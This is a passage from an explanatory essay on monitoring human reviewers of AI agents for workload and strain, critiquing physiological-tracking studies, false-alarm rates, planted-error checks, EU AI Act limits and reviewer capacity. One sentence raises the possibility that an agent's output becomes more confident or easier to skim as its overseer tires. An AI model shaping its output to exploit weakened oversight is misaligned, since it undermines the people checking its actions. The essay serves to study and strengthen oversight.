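|---|---|---|
| No digits | 65% | 66% |
| Previous digit | 42% | 49% |
| Two digits back | 66% | 57% |

When the researchers merged the two digit conditions, accuracy rose to 77%, but two thirds of the data then counted as "workload". A program that always answered "workload" would have been right 67% of the time.

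The model may also have detected speech rather than workload. It relied mostly on skin conductance, which speaking may itself change, and people spoke aloud in both digit conditions but not in the third. The researchers could test this by having people repeat each digit aloud without comparing it with anything.

Parts of the analysis would be hard to reproduce in live use. The researchers standardised each person's signals with data from the same session, but a live tracker wouldn't yet have data from later in the session. They also chose the two signals using all 37 people, including those they later tested the model on. They produced a running estimate in ten-second steps, but showed it for only one person, whose data had helped to train that version of the model. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how well the system tracks changes from moment to moment.

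The best signals may also depend on what makes the work harder. In another of the centre's experiments, *Understanding Effects and Physiological Correlates of Operator Workload Across Remote Assistance Scenarios*, heart rate and its variability changed with how often tasks arrived, while brief peaks in skin conductance changed with how complex the tasks were. A tracker that detected strain when a reviewer's queue grew might therefore miss it when the claims she reviewed became more complicated.

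### Testing on people the model has already seen

Accuracy can look much better if the same people supply the training and test data. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) measured this with voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The model ranked a patient's recording above a healthy person's in 89% of pairs when it had been trained on other recordings of the same people, but in only 69% when it was tested on new people. In a teaching example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), with 20 segments of brain recordings from each of 30 people, accuracy drops similarly, from 97% to 71%.

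In both cases each person has the same label throughout, so a model can do well by recognising the person. Strain comes and goes, so recognising Anna isn't enough to tell whether she is strained, but overlap between the training and test data can still inflate the results. Two windows half a minute apart may come from the same claim, under the same light, while she sits in the same position. If the software is trained on one and tested on the other, it may recognise the situation without having learned anything general about strain.

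Models that track strain are often less accurate for people they weren't trained on. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), which used data from wearable sensors, average accuracy on new people was 72% for a dataset on stress and exercise but only 50% for one on cognitive load, and it varied widely from person to person. The models did better on new sessions than on new people.

If an employer plans to calibrate the tracker for each reviewer, a fair test would use the same people on later days rather than new people. Luo and colleagues did something similar within one session by training on five of a person's six drives and testing on the sixth. The average F1 score was 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for new people. With pupil size alone, the score was 0.95 for one participant but 0.59 for another, which is not much better than chance with two levels of load.

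### When strain is rare

Even a good detector gives many false alarms if people are strained only occasionally. Suppose a reviewer is strained in 10 of 100 intervals, and the detector has 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the strained intervals) and 80% specificity (it leaves 80% of the others unflagged). It would correctly flag 8 strained intervals and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90.

| | Strained | Not strained | Total |
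|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| No alarm | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| **Total** | **10** | **90** | **100** |

Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31%, are correct. With 30-second intervals, an eight-hour shift would produce about 250 alarms, roughly one every two minutes, and 173 of them would be false. The reviewer would soon ignore them, as people do on submarines and hospital wards.

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of the alarms correct. If it lowered sensitivity to 50% and raised specificity to 95%, there would be 5 true alarms and 4.5 false ones per 100 intervals, so 53% of the alarms would be correct. But the detector would miss half of the strained intervals.

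The same problem affects the remote-assistance results. The researchers suggest that when their model classifies workload as high, people can be 57% certain that it is right. This figure depends on high workload making up a third of the data. The published results imply that the model also classified about 25% of the other cases as high workload. If 10% of a real shift were high workload and the rest were split evenly between low and medium, only 23% of the model's high-workload classifications would be right.

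How much false alarms matter depends on what an alarm triggers. A suggestion to look away from the screen for half a minute does little harm, but sending the reviewer's claims to a colleague 173 times a day would create the overload that the system is supposed to prevent.

### Combining signals

Bayesian estimators deal with rarity directly, because they start from how common strain is and adjust that figure as evidence arrives. Luo and colleagues combined four models this way, one based on pupil size and three on where and how people looked. In simplified form, with each model giving a verdict $v_i$ of "strained" or "not strained",

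$$\frac{P(\text{strained}\mid v)}{P(\text{not strained}\mid v)}=\frac{P(\text{strained})}{P(\text{not strained})}\prod_i\frac{P(v_i\mid\text{strained})}{P(v_i\mid\text{not strained})}$$

Suppose a pupil model is right 80% of the time in either state, and a gaze model 65%. The pupil model classifies a window of time as "strained", which multiplies the odds of strain by 0.80/0.20, or 4. The gaze model classifies the same window as "not strained", which multiplies them by 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The probability of strain is then 68% if half of all windows are strained, but 19% if only a tenth are. Luo and colleagues' test took its starting probability from training data with equal amounts of both levels of load, so an employer would have to replace it.

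The combined estimate scored 0.82, compared with 0.77 for the pupil model alone. The formula treats the verdicts as independent once the true state is known, which is doubtful when three of the models use the same gaze recording. A reflection on the reviewer's glasses could cause errors in all three, and the formula would count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

The workload labels in this experiment were based on time pressure. Twenty-four students shared the steering of a simulated military vehicle with an automated system while checking sets of images for threats. They had 1.5 seconds per set under high load and 6.5 seconds under moderate load, with a white screen for one second between sets. If each set stayed up for the full time, the screen was white 40% of the time under high load and 13% under moderate load. This difference would have changed the light reaching the students'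 eyes and the timing of their eye movements, so the models may partly have been detecting differences in the display rather than in workload.

Luo and colleagues estimated workload but didn't test whether acting on their estimate would help. They cite earlier work in which shared steering that responded to workload improved driving.

### Robots that respond to workload

Aygun, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Online Human Workload Detection for Behavior Adaptation in Autonomous Robot Teammates*. At Tufts University, pairs of people in virtual reality worked with two robots on a simulated space station. They had to mark rock formations on a map while repairing damaged power tubes. For each repair, a person had to switch the tube off, a robot had to fix it, and a person had to switch it back on.

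Each participant first watched a screen go from black to white in 18 steps. The software used this to estimate how their pupils responded to light, and later subtracted that effect from their pupil size. Each person's threshold was two standard deviations above the average of their processed pupil signal during a five-minute practice with rising demands.

The system then checked both people every 30 seconds. If neither had exceeded the threshold, the robots patrolled the station and reported only which wing had a damaged tube. If either person had exceeded it, the robots named the exact tube, waited beside it and reminded the people that it needed repair. The robots couldn't look for damage elsewhere while they waited.

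| Average per ten-minute run | Standard robots | Adaptive robots |
|---|---|---|
| Tubes repaired | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Tubes permanently broken | 12.2 | 9.2 |
| Final health of the station | 37.1 | 47.9 |
| Correct marks on the map | 16.6 | 20.2 |

All the differences except the one in map marks were significant. Teams with adaptive robots did better, but the experiment doesn't show that tracking workload was the reason. The robots spent 80% of the time in their adaptive mode, where they gave more precise information and more reminders, and they might have helped just as much if they had stayed in that mode throughout. Aygun and colleagues argue that this would have made things worse because the robots would have stopped patrolling, but they didn't test it.

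A better comparison would give each team robots that adapted at the times recorded for another team. Those robots would provide the same amount of help, but its timing would not depend on the current team's workload. If the adaptive robots still did better, their advantage would come from the tracking itself.

The 80% may also result from the alarm rule, which triggered if either person had a single high moment in 30 seconds. If a signal follows a normal distribution, about 2.3% of moments lie more than two standard deviations above the average. If each second were independent, one person would cross the threshold in about half of all 30-second windows, and at least one of two people would in about 75%. This estimate is rough because real pupil signals change more slowly, but it suggests that the robots could have adapted most of the time even without unusual workload.

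The software also squared the difference between actual and expected pupil size, so a pupil 0.3 mm smaller than expected counted as much as one 0.3 mm larger. An exhausted person whose pupils had shrunk could therefore set off the same response as someone working hard.

Only 13 of the 24 pairs had usable results. Technical problems ruled out eight, and Aygun and colleagues excluded three more because the workload estimate never triggered any adaptation. Excluding those three is reasonable for testing whether the help works, but an employer would also want to know that the system never adapted for three of the 16 pairs with working equipment.

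### Cheaper signals

An employer can learn a lot about reviewers without sensors. Each source of information has its own delay and its own blind spot.

| Signal | When it is available | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils and skin conductance | Within seconds or minutes | Effort or arousal | Many false alarms |
| Review time | After each claim | Whether there was time for a proper check | A fast expert resembles a careless reviewer |
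| Queue length | At any time | Whether there is enough time for the work | It is the same for a rested and an exhausted reviewer |
| Planted errors | After days or weeks for one person | Whether she catches errors of that kind | There can be only a few each day |

Review time is more useful when compared with the difficulty of the work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people take longer as an agent's actions become more complex. If the refund reviewer spends 20 seconds on a claim with one attachment and 20 seconds on a claim with six, she probably isn't reading the attachments. They also suggest checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires, which might mean the agent is adapting to weaker oversight.

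Planted errors produce results too slowly to warn of strain in a single reviewer. If she gets five a day and normally catches 80% of them, she will still catch three or fewer on about a quarter of days by chance. Pooling results across a team solves much of this problem. A team of 20 would produce 2,000 results in 20 working days, or 250 for each hour of an eight-hour shift. The share caught in any given hour would then have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If that share dropped from 80% to 65% in the last two hours, the shop would have good reason to shorten shifts or move difficult claims to the morning, even without pupil measurements.

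The shop would have to stop planted claims from reaching payment, and vary the errors so that reviewers didn't learn to recognise them. It should also tell reviewers that it plants errors, even if it doesn't say where.

### Consent and gaming

Reviewers can't freely consent to monitoring if they think they will lose their jobs for refusing. The recordings can also reveal more than an employer needs to know, since illness or private worries can affect the same signals as work. A less intrusive system would process the recordings on the reviewer's own computer, show the results only to her, and delete the raw data. Managers could receive averages for teams large enough to hide individuals.

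Who sees the data also affects how people behave. If a high strain score leads to a break, a reviewer can raise her score by doing mental arithmetic or darkening her screen. If a high score makes her look weak, she may avoid hard claims. She can look thorough by leaving a claim open while she does something else, which lengthens her recorded review time, and colleagues can warn each other about planted errors. Managers can misuse the data too, for example by lengthening a reviewer's queue because her strain score is low.

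### What EU law allows

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act has restricted some of this monitoring by banning AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban covers both employers who use such systems and companies that sell them, in physical and virtual workplaces. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25* gives the imbalance of power at work as one reason for the ban. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment.

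The European Commission's guidelines treat fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* cites their example of a system that doesn't count as emotion recognition, one that infers a pilot's or driver's fatigue and suggests breaks to prevent accidents. A tracker that detects only a reviewer's fatigue would probably fall outside the ban on emotion recognition for the same reason.

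It is less clear whether the ban covers strain, because strain can include anxiety and frustration. A model trained on frustration ratings would infer an emotion, even if its maker sold it as a fatigue detector. Employers can't easily avoid the ban by calling the system a wellbeing or safety measure. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) reports that the Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, and that detecting burnout or depression at work remains prohibited.

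Replacing the camera with a keyboard log doesn't necessarily avoid the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* says the ban includes inferring emotions from keystrokes. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* says the ban doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text without biometric data. Counting the planted errors a reviewer catches doesn't involve inferring emotions.

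The AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which gives employers a reason to care whether their reviewers can still do the job. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, it now starts on 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. National Law Review notes that standalone systems include AI used in employment, so a tracker that employers use to evaluate reviewers could itself face the duties for high-risk systems. Unlike those duties, the ban on inferring emotions already applies.

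### Monitor reviewers or limit their load?

The best argument for monitoring is that oversight can fail without anyone noticing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become saturated long before a specific failure gets through. They may not realise it, since most people who missed silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment were confident in the code. A limit of 30 claims an hour is also the same for everyone, including a reviewer who slept badly or one who has just had three unusually hard claims, whereas a tracker could in principle respond to such differences.

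The argument for limiting load is that the main causes of strain are already visible. A shop that sends a reviewer 67 minutes of checking for each hour she works can tell without a camera that she has too little time. Using sensors can also shift responsibility onto her, because the shop may then treat her strain as the problem instead of the length of the queue.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending reviewers less work can even make oversight safer, because their attention is finite. Suppose a filter passes 60% of an agent's dangerous actions to a reviewer who has time to catch 90% of those she sees, so that together they stop 54%. A stricter filter passes on 95% of the dangerous actions along with hundreds of harmless ones, but the overwhelmed reviewer catches only 40% of the dangerous ones she sees, so the total stopped falls to 38%.

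On present evidence, limiting reviewers' workload should come first, with planted errors used to check whether the limit is low enough. A tracker would be worth adding if using it to time breaks helped reviewers catch more errors than the same number of breaks on a fixed schedule. None of the trackers described here has been shown to do this.
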